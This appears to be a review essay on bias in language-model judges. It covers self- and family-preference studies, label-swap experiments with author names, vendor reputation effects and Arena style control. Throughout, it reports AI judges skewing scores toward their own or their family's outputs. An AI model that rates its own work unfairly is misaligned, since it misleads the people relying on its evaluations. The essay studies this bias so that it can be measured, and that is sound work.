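In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human ratings as an outside standard for measuring bias in the models' ratings. They collected responses to 596 prompts from nine models: three Claude models, two GPT models, two Llamas and two Mistrals. Three trained people rated each response on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The nine models then rated all the responses on the same scales.

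Their regression predicts the score a judge gives from five ingredients:

judge's score = judge's baseline + β × human score + γ (if the response is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from the judge's family) + an adjustment for the quality being rated

The baseline accounts for how strict or lenient a judge is, and β measures how closely it follows human opinion. In one of the paper's illustrations, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the baseline is zero. If people give two responses 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's response and 0.65 to its own. The extra 0.25 is γ, the judge's self-preference, because people rated the two responses equally.

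The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than the human scores justified. Judges in the GPT and Claude families also overrated other models from their own family. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own responses. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. The judges' scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by only about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference.

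Imprecise human ratings could produce part of this pattern. If people miss some of the difference between a strong model and a weak one, a judge that scores the difference accurately will appear to favour itself when it is the strong model and to underrate itself when it is the weak one. The positive results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the negative one for Llama 3 8B fit this explanation. Removing the two weakest models' responses reduced the estimates slightly, though those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant.

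Family preference is harder to explain this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were not especially strong models, so the human raters are less likely to have underrated them. The result also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length, and when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from language models in other families.

Because the regression includes human scores, it could in principle reveal a dislike shared by all judges if it had one more term, for the vendor whose model wrote the response, regardless of the judge. A negative value would mean that judges rate that vendor's work lower than people do. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did not include this term, but they have released their data and code, so others could add it.

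Leaving the term out also affects the results they do report. If judges from every vendor liked GPT's style more than people do, the GPT judges' part of that shared taste would count as self-preference or family preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people and judges share any other biases. Awuni and colleagues' comparison does not need this assumption, because a taste shared by all judges cancels out. Both methods find family preference, and they have different weaknesses, so the finding is more believable than it would be from either method alone. The two studies disagree about Llama, for which Awuni and colleagues found a small positive lift, but they tested different versions of it.

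### Grading against a checklist

An overall verdict leaves a judge plenty of room for taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether a checklist removes that room. The judge answers yes or no to separate criteria, such as whether a response contains no commas. Twelve models from five families wrote responses, and each model judged the responses of all twelve, including its own.

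For two of Pombal and colleagues' benchmarks, a program can determine whether a response meets each criterion. They therefore looked only at failures and counted how often a judge wrongly marked them as passes. They divided a judge's rate of such mistakes on its own responses by its rate on responses from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On a test of following simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two judges' results were statistically significant. On a programming test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as unrelated models' failing code, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was 6 times as likely. The two Claude judges had ratios of 1.7 and 1.8, while Qwen's largest model and two of the Gemma models showed no significant self-preference.

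The ratio of 20 compares one small error rate with an even smaller one, since GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly. Pombal and colleagues considered whether GPT-5's failures were harder to spot because a strong model makes subtler mistakes. They grouped the responses by how often all twelve judges got them wrong and recalculated the ratio in each group. It fell to zero in the easiest of the four groups but was still between 7 and 15 in the other three.

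Another possible cause is that a model misreads a programming problem the same way when writing the code and when checking it. The judge would then pass its own failing program without preferring anything about the text. Sorting by average difficulty would not rule this out.

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. It has no answer key, so they used the majority vote of the largest judge from each family as their reference. After adjusting for each judge's overall strictness, they compared its score for every model with the score from that vote, on a 100-point scale. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points, and Gemma 4B, the smallest Gemma, by 10.9. The Claude judges were no more lenient with their own failures than with those of other families, and both Llama judges were stricter with their own.

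Nine of the other eleven judges scored GPT-5 lower than the reference did, including gpt-oss-120b, which is also an OpenAI model. The two exceptions were both Anthropic models. The judges that marked GPT-5 down most also tended to overrate Gemma 4B. Six judges besides Gemma 4B itself overrated it, and all six underrated GPT-5 by 3 to 8 points. Weaker judges would produce this pattern without any bias against OpenAI if they had trouble telling good answers from bad ones and so scored the best and worst models closer to the middle.

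The same results show no general tendency to mark Anthropic down. Of the ten judges from other vendors, eight scored Claude Haiku 4.5 above the reference, but only four scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 above it. Most of the differences for Sonnet were under one point. However, the reference was a vote by language models, so a bias against Anthropic that most of them shared would have lowered the reference too.

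A checklist seems to reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that it was considerably worse when the same kinds of judge compared two responses directly. Combining judges by majority vote reduced self-preference further but did not eliminate it.

Their evidence on causes differs from that of Awuni and colleagues. They found that self-preference correlated more with length and a judge's ability to recognise its own text than with how predictable the text was. Both findings may be correct, since this one concerns self-preference under a checklist rather than family preference in direct comparisons. Still, the difference means that familiarity is not yet an established explanation for vendor bias in general.

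### Judges and candidates that make the same mistakes

Model family may be the wrong category for analysing judges' bias. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour any model whose errors resemble their own, whichever vendor made it.

Goel and colleagues first needed a measure of resemblance that didn't simply reward accuracy, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions by chance. Their measure has the form

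similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity measure counts two models as agreeing only if they choose the same answer, so different wrong answers count as disagreement. Suppose two models are each right on half of a set of four-option questions. By chance they would agree about 33% of the time. If they actually agree 60% of the time, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.4. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

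They then gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free form. The similarity scores came from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges marked each free-form answer right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% correct against 41%.

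For every judge, higher similarity went with higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this came from accuracy, because good models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, all statistically significant.

The likely explanation is that a judge without an answer key can check answers only against its own knowledge. It marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer, and marks a correct answer wrong if it would have got the question wrong itself.

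This suggests that a vendor whose models are unlike the rest could lose with every other vendor's judge, even if its work is just as good. This is an inference from Goel and colleagues' results, and they did not test it. In an invented example, four vendors' models each get 80% of the questions right. Three make identical mistakes, while the fourth, X, gets different questions wrong. Each judge marks an answer correct if it matches its own.

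The three similar vendors' judges give one another 100%. They give X about 64%, the share of questions that both X and the judge get right (0.8 × 0.8). X's judge gives X 100% and the others about 64%. Averaged over all four judges, X scores 73% and the others 91%. Leaving out self-ratings, as MemClaw does, widens the gap to 64% against 88%. In the column comparison, X's judge would also look the most biased of the four, with a lift of 36 points compared with 12 for the others, although none of the judges is biased for or against X.

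Real models are far from this extreme, and many questions people ask chatbots have no single right answer. Goel and colleagues also report that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, a vendor that trained its models differently would stand out more. This could have contributed to Claude's last place in Karpathy's council if Claude differed more from the other three models than they did from each other, but Karpathy did not measure that.

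Keeping the lower of two judges' scores, another common safeguard, would not protect X either. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) scored each explanation this way with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly to limit self-preference. This stops a judge from raising its own vendor's score, but one judge's bias against another vendor is still enough to lower that vendor's score. As an outside check, two people scored a sample without seeing which model had written each explanation, and their scores agreed well with the judges'.

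### Panels that found little or no family preference

Tests for family preference in other recent panels have found almost none. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) asked models to read academic papers and reconstruct the cause-and-effect diagrams that the papers' human authors had drawn. The judge was DeepSeek v3.2 and one of the candidates was DeepSeek R1, so the researchers checked whether the judge favoured R1.

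Saklad and colleagues compared the DeepSeek judge's scores with those of Gemini 3 Flash on the same outputs, much as Awuni and colleagues compared judges on the same candidate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two judges differed by 0.128 on outputs from DeepSeek R1, 0.114 on those from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.122 on those from Alibaba's QwQ 32B. If the DeepSeek judge had favoured its own family, the gap for R1 should have been clearly different from the other two. It was within about 0.01 of them, and the researchers concluded that they could detect no family bias.

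With 89 to 292 outputs from each model, the test could have missed a bias of two or three points in a hundred, but not a large one. It also covered only one model family. The judge could check outputs against the original paper and the human-drawn diagram, so the kind of mistake that Goel and colleagues describe was less likely.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Its three judges were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, the same large models that Awuni and colleagues used from those families. The judges compared pieces of feedback on short stories, a task with no right answer, and each saw every pair in both orders. Stahl and colleagues checked for family preferences and describe them as "only minor".

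This may not contradict Awuni and colleagues, since a lift of 3 to 8 points is arguably minor too. The candidates also differed. Many were small models that Stahl and colleagues had trained further to give better feedback, and that training may have made their writing less familiar to judges from the same family. A majority vote among the three judges would have reduced any remaining preference.

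These results, together with the absence of family preference in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' Llama and Mistral judges, suggest that not all judges have this preference. It appears in some judges on some tasks, and it is usually small enough that detecting it depends on the panel's design.

Human ratings can help show whether a vendor's low rank reflects bias. With a simple, open-ended prompt, Stahl and colleagues' panel ranked feedback from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash below that from Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller Google model, on all three collections of stories. Five people with experience in writing or editing also rated a sample of the feedback for constructiveness, and they gave Gemini 3.19 out of 5 and the small Gemma 3.55. The human ratings agree with the panel, so there is little reason to suspect that bias put Gemini behind, even though one of the judges was a Gemma model and could have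 favoured its own family.

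## What happens when only the author's name changes

A label-swap experiment measures a label effect directly. The experimenter gives a judge the same text several times, attributes it to a different author each time and compares the scores. For judge j, text t and names A and B,

label effect = score(j, t, A) − score(j, t, B)

The text contributes equally to both scores, so its quality, length and style cancel out and the experimenter needs no outside standard.

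The meaning of the result still depends on which names the experimenter compares. A judge that scores an answer lower when it is labelled "Google" than when it has no label may be biased against Google, or it may score any answer attributed to a named model lower. Testing an invented model name as well would separate these explanations. A preference for answers labelled with the judge's own name is harder to interpret, because the judge might favour the name as its own or because the vendor has a good reputation.

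### Thirty blog posts under borrowed names

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025) reports a small experiment of this kind with ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a post of about 200 words for each of ten titles, then judged all 30 posts under four conditions: no names, the true names, and two sets of false names. In one false set, ChatGPT's posts carried Gemini's name, Gemini's carried Claude's, and Claude's carried ChatGPT's. The other set rotated the names in the opposite direction.

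The judges picked the best post for each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. With three posts per title, an even split would give each writer 33% of the votes. The table shows how often each judge voted for its own posts, depending on the author name shown above them. Dashes mark values that Saraf and colleagues chart but do not state separately.

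| Judge, voting on its own posts | No name | "ChatGPT" | "Claude" | "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | – | 26% |
| Claude | 47% | 54% | 60% | 18% |
| Gemini | 45% | – | 51% | 11% |

Every judge gave its own posts 24 to 34 percentage points fewer votes when they carried Gemini's name than when they carried no name. Gemini itself gave its posts 11% of its votes under their true name and 51% under Claude's. Claude's name generally helped any text that carried it. Saraf and colleagues report that changing the name shifted votes by up to 50 points and ratings, converted to percentages, by up to 12. Ratings for informativeness changed most, while those for conciseness hardly changed.

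Votes exaggerate small differences in ratings. Suppose a judge would rate three posts 85, 84 and 83 out of 100. If the author's name added three points to the last post, that post would win, and its share of first places could go from none to all. A swing of 50 percentage points in votes therefore doesn't mean that the judge's opinion of the text changed by half.

The votes also combine the effects of several names, because all three posts for a title changed names together. Claude voted for its own posts more often when they were labelled "ChatGPT" than when they had no name, but ChatGPT's posts were labelled "Gemini" in the same condition. Claude's posts may have gained votes only because their strongest rival was given an unpopular name. Changing one name at a time would have avoided this problem.

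Gemini's posts also did badly without any names, getting only 7% to 12% of the votes from ChatGPT and Claude. Under the true names, they got about 1% of ChatGPT's votes and none of Claude's, a drop of at most 12 percentage points. Most of Gemini's low standing with these two judges must have come from the posts themselves, or from how the judges reacted to their style.

Ten titles is also a very small sample. A share as small as 1.34% can't come from ten votes, so each judge must have voted on the same titles many times. Repetition shows how consistent a judge is about those posts, but it is little evidence of how the judge would treat others. Saraf and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

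Still, the changes in Gemini's votes are too large to dismiss, so something about the two names affected it. Self-preference is an unlikely explanation, since Gemini voted against its own name. Showing Anthropic's name helped Anthropic, so the result doesn't explain why Claude came last in Karpathy's council, whose members saw no names.

### "Your own" and "another language model"

Claude's votes are harder to interpret. It favoured its own posts more when they carried its name, but this could have been a bias towards its own work or an expectation that Claude models write well. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, make this objection to Saraf and colleagues' design. They also point out that the blog posts had recognisable styles, which could have affected how judges responded to the labels.

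Their own experiment used 200 ready-made sentences and no generated text. Each sentence described an event, character, setting or feature of style that a story might have. Ten models each chose the 20 sentences they considered most useful for writing one story, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated each of the 300 sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how far the elements depended on one another, and whether there was a story worth telling.

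Every model chose from the same sentences, so no set had its chooser's own wording or layout. But the models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

In the first experiment the judges saw no labels. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets, with GPT-5.5 favouring its own by 0.86 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.51. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. But the judges generally agreed about which models chose well, and most of them scored GPT-5.5's sets highly. Chae and colleagues therefore used a regression that allowed for how strict each judge was and how good each model's sets were to estimate how much a judge added to the scores of its own sets.

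Estimated self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges, but 0.003 when Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 were excluded. Those two had put at least 81% of their scores on two adjacent values for every criterion, so they barely distinguished good sets from bad ones. Such a judge can appear to favour itself without doing so. If it gives everything about 6 and its own sets happen to be weak, the 6 it gives them shows up in the regression as self-preference.

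This doesn't show that every judge was impartial. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, the average was no longer statistically significant, but the effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across judges. Some judges may have favoured their own sets while others disfavoured them. Like the blind panels, the regression can't detect a dislike that all the judges share.

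In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired a judge's own set with one from another model that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge then scored each set separately under two labels, one describing it as "your own selection" and the other attributing it to "another language model". Half the labels were therefore false, and none named a vendor.

| What the judge read | Judge had chosen the set | Another model had chosen it |
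|---|---|---|
| "your own selection" | 4.92 | 4.91 |
| "another language model" | 4.50 | 4.48 |

Labelling the set "your own" raised the average score by 0.43 points, about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7. Who had really chosen the set made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label, by between 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.65 for the smaller of two Qwen models. The gap was 0.30 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.32 for GPT-5.5.

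Chae and colleagues also compared these scores with the unlabelled ones, to see whether judges were raising their own work or lowering other models'. Six judges did both. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro raised sets labelled as their own but did not reliably lower the rest, while GPT-5.5 lowered other models' sets without raising its own. This breakdown is less certain than the gap between the two labels, because the labelled prompts also included a sentence about how the set was chosen. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels than it did without a label, possibly because of that extra sentence.

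A follow-up with 90 research proposals gave a more mixed result. Another model first rewrote the proposals in a common style, and the ten judges then scored them from 1 to 10. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

These experiments separate how a judge treats outputs labelled as its own from the effect of any vendor's reputation. If judges on a panel see the names and raise the scores of outputs labelled as their own, the increases would cancel out only if they were all the same size, and Claude, GPT and Gemini did not all react equally. A vendor without a judge on the panel would get no increase.

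The results also make Gemini's votes in the blog experiment more surprising. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored sets 0.30 points higher when they were described as its own, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Flash was less favourable to posts with Gemini's name on them. Either the older model did not treat that name as its own, or the name had a negative effect that outweighed self-preference.

### Code with a name attached

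A code-review experiment from September 2026 included invented names, which Saraf and colleagues' design lacked. Three open-weight models acted as reviewers: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each had to decide whether to accept a short Python program or send it for testing. According to the prompt, a test would take three minutes and accepting a bug would waste two hours. The experimenter changed only the line naming the model that had submitted the program, and recorded the probability the reviewer gave to accepting it.

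The main results came from 63 programs, each in two versions, one correct and one with a planted bug. Qwen strongly preferred Anthropic's names when the prompt was in English. Every Claude name did better than every Qwen name, and Qwen's own family came last among the twelve families of names. Qwen's chance of accepting a program averaged about 12% with no name and about 31% with "Claude Opus 4.6".

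OpenAI's gpt-oss behaved differently. Any name made it more cautious, and even the description "an external assistant", which has no reputation, lowered its chance of accepting a program by 20 percentage points. Among the names, it was most lenient with OpenAI's and strictest with Gemma's, which changed 34 of 126 decisions from accepting to testing. Comparing named programs only with unnamed ones would have made gpt-oss look biased against every vendor.

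The effect of the name also depended on the language of the prompt. The experimenter translated the instructions into Polish and Chinese, leaving the programs and names unchanged. With English instructions, an invented name made Qwen more likely to accept a program, but with Polish or Chinese instructions it made Qwen less likely to do so. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Language | Invented name, compared with none | "Claude Opus 4.6", compared with none | Claude's advantage over an invented name |
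|---|---|---|---|
| English | +7.7 | +18.9 | 11.2 |
| Polish | −2.1 | +3.1 | 5.2 |
| Chinese | −3.1 | +8.0 | 11.1 |

Claude's advantage over an invented name persisted in translation, although it was smaller in Polish. Qwen slightly favoured American vendors over Chinese ones in English, but slightly favoured Chinese vendors in the other languages. A researcher who tested only one language could easily have reported either preference as a general fact about Qwen.

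The reviewers did not agree on a ranking of vendors. Each reviewer's ranking was fairly stable across two halves of the programs, so the rankings were not just noise. But in the main English test, the correlations between reviewers were all close to zero or weakly negative, with wide margins of error. Two of the three comparisons used only seven names, so the test could have missed a modest shared ranking. The results are less consistent with a strong one, in which every reviewer puts Claude at the top and Google at the bottom. Gemma, for example, ranked Mistral's names first and Anthropic's around the middle.

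This weakens Saraf and colleagues' general conclusion. Qwen favoured Claude's name and gpt-oss was harsher towards Google's, which fits their findings, but Gemma's order does not. Their three judges may have shared preferences that other judges don't, or blog posts may bring out different associations than code does. The code-review experiment is also limited because the reviewers answered without reasoning first and the experimenter checked only ten of the programs by hand, leaving the other 53 to a Claude agent.

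*The Quiet Bundling* also tested labels on code and found a much smaller effect. Two coding agents, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, graded 25 Python snippets randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code attributed to its own company. Claude graded code attributed to the two companies about equally and preferred code it believed a person had written. Grading a snippet differs from deciding whether to skip a test, where a small shift in trust can change the decision.

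### People, machines and nationalities

Other research gives some support to the finding that Claude prefers a human author. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and a panel of language models chose which of two texts better captured a particular style. Both people and models were strongly influenced by whether they thought a human or an AI had written a text. This kind of bias would lower every AI vendor's scores, so it would matter mainly when a judge compares a model's work with a person's.

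The largest label experiment found a much smaller difference. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models each write 50 statements on each of 24 controversial topics, such as lockdowns and the status of Taiwan. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. The conditions included no author, "a person", people from three countries, an unnamed language model, and each of the four models by name.

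When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. Attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for xAI's Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini. In the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale takes the lower scores as a sign of "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". That is strong wording for differences below one point, especially as agreement rose for one of the four judges. With so many ratings, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

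Nationality had a much larger effect. When the prompt attributed statements to "a person from China", the average agreement of DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, fell by 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. In one case, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

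Germani and Spitale suggest that the judges' scores depended on whether a statement matched the views expected of its author. Similarly, Grok 2 scored an essay in favour of public healthcare at 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". A label can therefore change a score even if the judge doesn't rate the author's abilities poorly, perhaps because the text seems unlikely to come from that author.

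A vendor's name can have the same effect. DeepSeek gave another pro-independence statement 50% agreement with no author but 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek as the author. The drop reflects the politics expected of the vendor and is not evidence about whether DeepSeek thinks its own writing is bad. An experiment that asks for agreement with political claims may therefore be a poor guide to how judges score a programming answer or a summary.

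Three of the four judges also agreed less with statements described as their own, whereas all ten of Chae and colleagues' judges scored their own selections higher. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this contrast. Rating the quality of a story idea encourages a judge to approve of its earlier choice, while a model told that a controversial opinion is its own may distance itself from that opinion.

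### Opinions about the companies themselves

A judge can prefer one company to another without applying that preference to their work. In *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish tested for preferences between companies by asking four models to choose a supplier for an imaginary company. The proposals were identical except for the vendor's name: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the Chinese company Z.ai. He rotated their order and ran more than 5,000 trials. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and open-weight gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

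Both OpenAI models showed a marked preference for OpenAI, even though the prompt did not identify their maker. This is consistent with self-preference, but a model might also choose OpenAI because it is the best-known supplier. Pinkowish also gave models true and false statements about their creator, and reports that these changed which vendor they recommended. This test changes the judge's stated identity but keeps the names on the proposals the same, which can help separate loyalty from reputation. If a model switches to whichever company it was told is its maker, a fixed opinion of that company can't explain the switch.

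Position bias also affected these choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first proposal 33% of the time, the last 37%, and one of the two in the middle 30%.

*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* examined a similar question about rankings of models. It compared rankings produced by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, across subjects including coding and mathematics, with benchmark results. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, or one place in every five rankings. This assumes that the benchmarks are a fair standard.

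Both tests measure attitudes to vendors and don't directly measure attitudes to the vendors' outputs. A procurement assistant has little besides the name to distinguish identical proposals, so even a faint preference can decide the choice. A judge comparing two different answers has much more than the name to base its choice on.

### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic has published tests of whether its models favour themselves. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with that model, describes one in which Claude models faced decisions where one option was connected to the model itself. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four models compared.

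Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, repeated this test with a tool that writes and runs such scenarios automatically, and got a similar ranking of the four models. In a larger version with 16 models from several developers, Claude Opus 4.1 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the model had favoured itself. A score of 7 or more counted as bias. Opus 4.1's scores had agreed well with human scores on 40 sample conversations, but using one vendor's model to grade competitors' models for self-favouring risks the same bias the test is meant to measure.

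Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it could reason for longer. This was because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because its choices became more even-handed. Declining would be sensible in an adviser, but it would leave gaps in a benchmark that needs a score for every answer, and the reduction in bias might not carry over to judges that must give one.

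Anthropic later ran a test closer to a label swap for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. It checked whether Claude models rated transcripts more favourably when the prompt said that Claude had written them. According to the summary in *Section 4b*, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 added less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell between Haiku and the other two. Chae and colleagues found a larger gap for Opus 4.7, 0.30 points on a shorter scale, but they used a different task and compared "your own" with "another language model".

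Such tests are useful to a company that uses its own models to check one another. They cover only part of the question here, because they measure how Claude judges work attributed to Claude. Testing for vendor bias against Anthropic would require judges from OpenAI, Google and other companies to assess work under Claude's name, as Saraf and colleagues did on a small scale.

### Could models absorb reputations from training text?

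The usual explanation for label effects is that models learn companies' reputations from their training text. A judge might associate "Claude" with careful writing, for example, or "Gemini" with disappointing answers. Saraf and colleagues consider this possible, but they also mention later training and looser associations with the names, and do not settle on a cause.

The best evidence that models learn reputations comes from studying their preferences among sources other than AI vendors. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models on news outlets, academic publications and online shops. They gave each model two items with the same meaning, attributed them to different sources and asked which was better, controlling for order. Several models consistently preferred particular sources, and the larger models generally had stronger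 preferences.

Where models had strong preferences, their rankings of the sources were strongly correlated. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from much the same web pages, which would lead to similar rankings. The preferences also varied sensibly with the subject, which would not happen if models simply favoured familiar names. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% for papers on computer vision.

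The effect also seems to depend on whether the model recognises the name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave the service's full name, but in only 53% when it gave the handle on X. The model probably did not connect the handle with the organisation. If so, the name's effect came from what the model had learned about the organisation, not from a quirk of the prompt.

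Khan and colleagues also found evidence of causes later in training. They compared two models built on the same version of Llama, one trained by Meta to follow instructions and the other trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1. The two models had markedly different preferences, which their shared original training text alone can't explain. Christian and colleagues found a similar mix of early and later influences in reward models, whose inherited preferences between words shrank as preference training went on.

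The case is weaker for AI vendors. If the judges had all absorbed the same public reputations, they should rank the vendors alike, but the three code reviewers did not. A plausible reply is that models trained at different times learned different reputations, because opinions about AI companies change every few months, while news outlets have had decades to build theirs. But reputation would then explain agreement and disagreement equally well, so neither result can count for or against that explanation without more information about what each model was trained on.

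The names may also carry associations unrelated to AI. Claude is a man's first name and Gemini is a sign of the zodiac. If judges prefer human authors, a human-sounding name might help, but none of these experiments tested this. Controlling for it would require invented vendors, some with human-sounding names and some without.

Qwen's reaction to "Claude Opus 4.6" suggests that a reputation can attach to a brand, not only to a particular model. The experimenter believed that the three reviewers' training data ended too early to cover any model from 2025 or 2026. If so, Qwen's training data included no reviews of Opus 4.6, and Qwen must have responded to the "Claude Opus" part of the name. A vendor's new model would then start with the reputation of its predecessors, whether or not it resembled them.

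Some label effects go against the judge's own vendor, so self-preference can't explain all of them. Nobody has yet traced an AI vendor's label effect to the text that caused it. One way would be to take a model whose training data are public, count the favourable and unfavourable passages about each vendor, and see whether the balance predicts the model's label effects. A stronger test would train two copies of one model on articles about an invented vendor, one on praise and the other on complaints. Both copies would then score the same answers under that vendor's name, and any difference in their scores would have to come from the articles.

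## Human votes and the effect of style

People who don't know which company's model wrote an answer can still favour that company's style, and reward models trained on their choices can learn the same preference. The largest public record of such choices comes from Arena, where two randomly chosen models answer each visitor's prompt and the visitor votes without seeing the models' names. Arena's operators use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model.

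More votes reduce random error, but not the effect of a taste that many voters share. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site as Chatbot Arena, opens with a related puzzle about why Claude ranked so low when people's own experience suggested it was better.

### How style control works

LMSYS added terms for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

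Each β is a model's strength. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is the weight voters give that feature. The four features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases.

For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' token counts, divided by their sum (a token is a word or piece of a word). A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled every feature so that the weights could be compared.

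The regression can estimate the style weights from the votes because voters compare the same two models many times, and the difference in style between the answers varies. If models win more often when their answers are relatively long, the regression gives length a positive weight. Each model's β then estimates how it would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit lead in length gives an answer a 56% chance of beating one from an equally strong model. The same lead in lists gives it a 51% chance. A model that always had that lead in length would gain about 43 Elo points without being any stronger.

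### Who rose and who fell in 2024

The table shows some of the overall ranks before and after LMSYS controlled for style.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
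| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Both Claude models rose and both Grok models fell. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus moved from 14th to seventh. LMSYS's summary also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but the model's overall rank didn't change, and it rose only one place on hard prompts.

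Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o mini dropped five places, while the May version of GPT-4o and several older GPT-4 models rose. Voters' style preferences therefore did not simply favour OpenAI, and averaging the changes by vendor would have hidden most of them.

Although length had by far the largest weight, formatting affected Claude 3 Opus's rank more. Controlling for length alone raised the model two places, and controlling for formatting alone raised it eight. Some of the eight-place rise may be due to length, because long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

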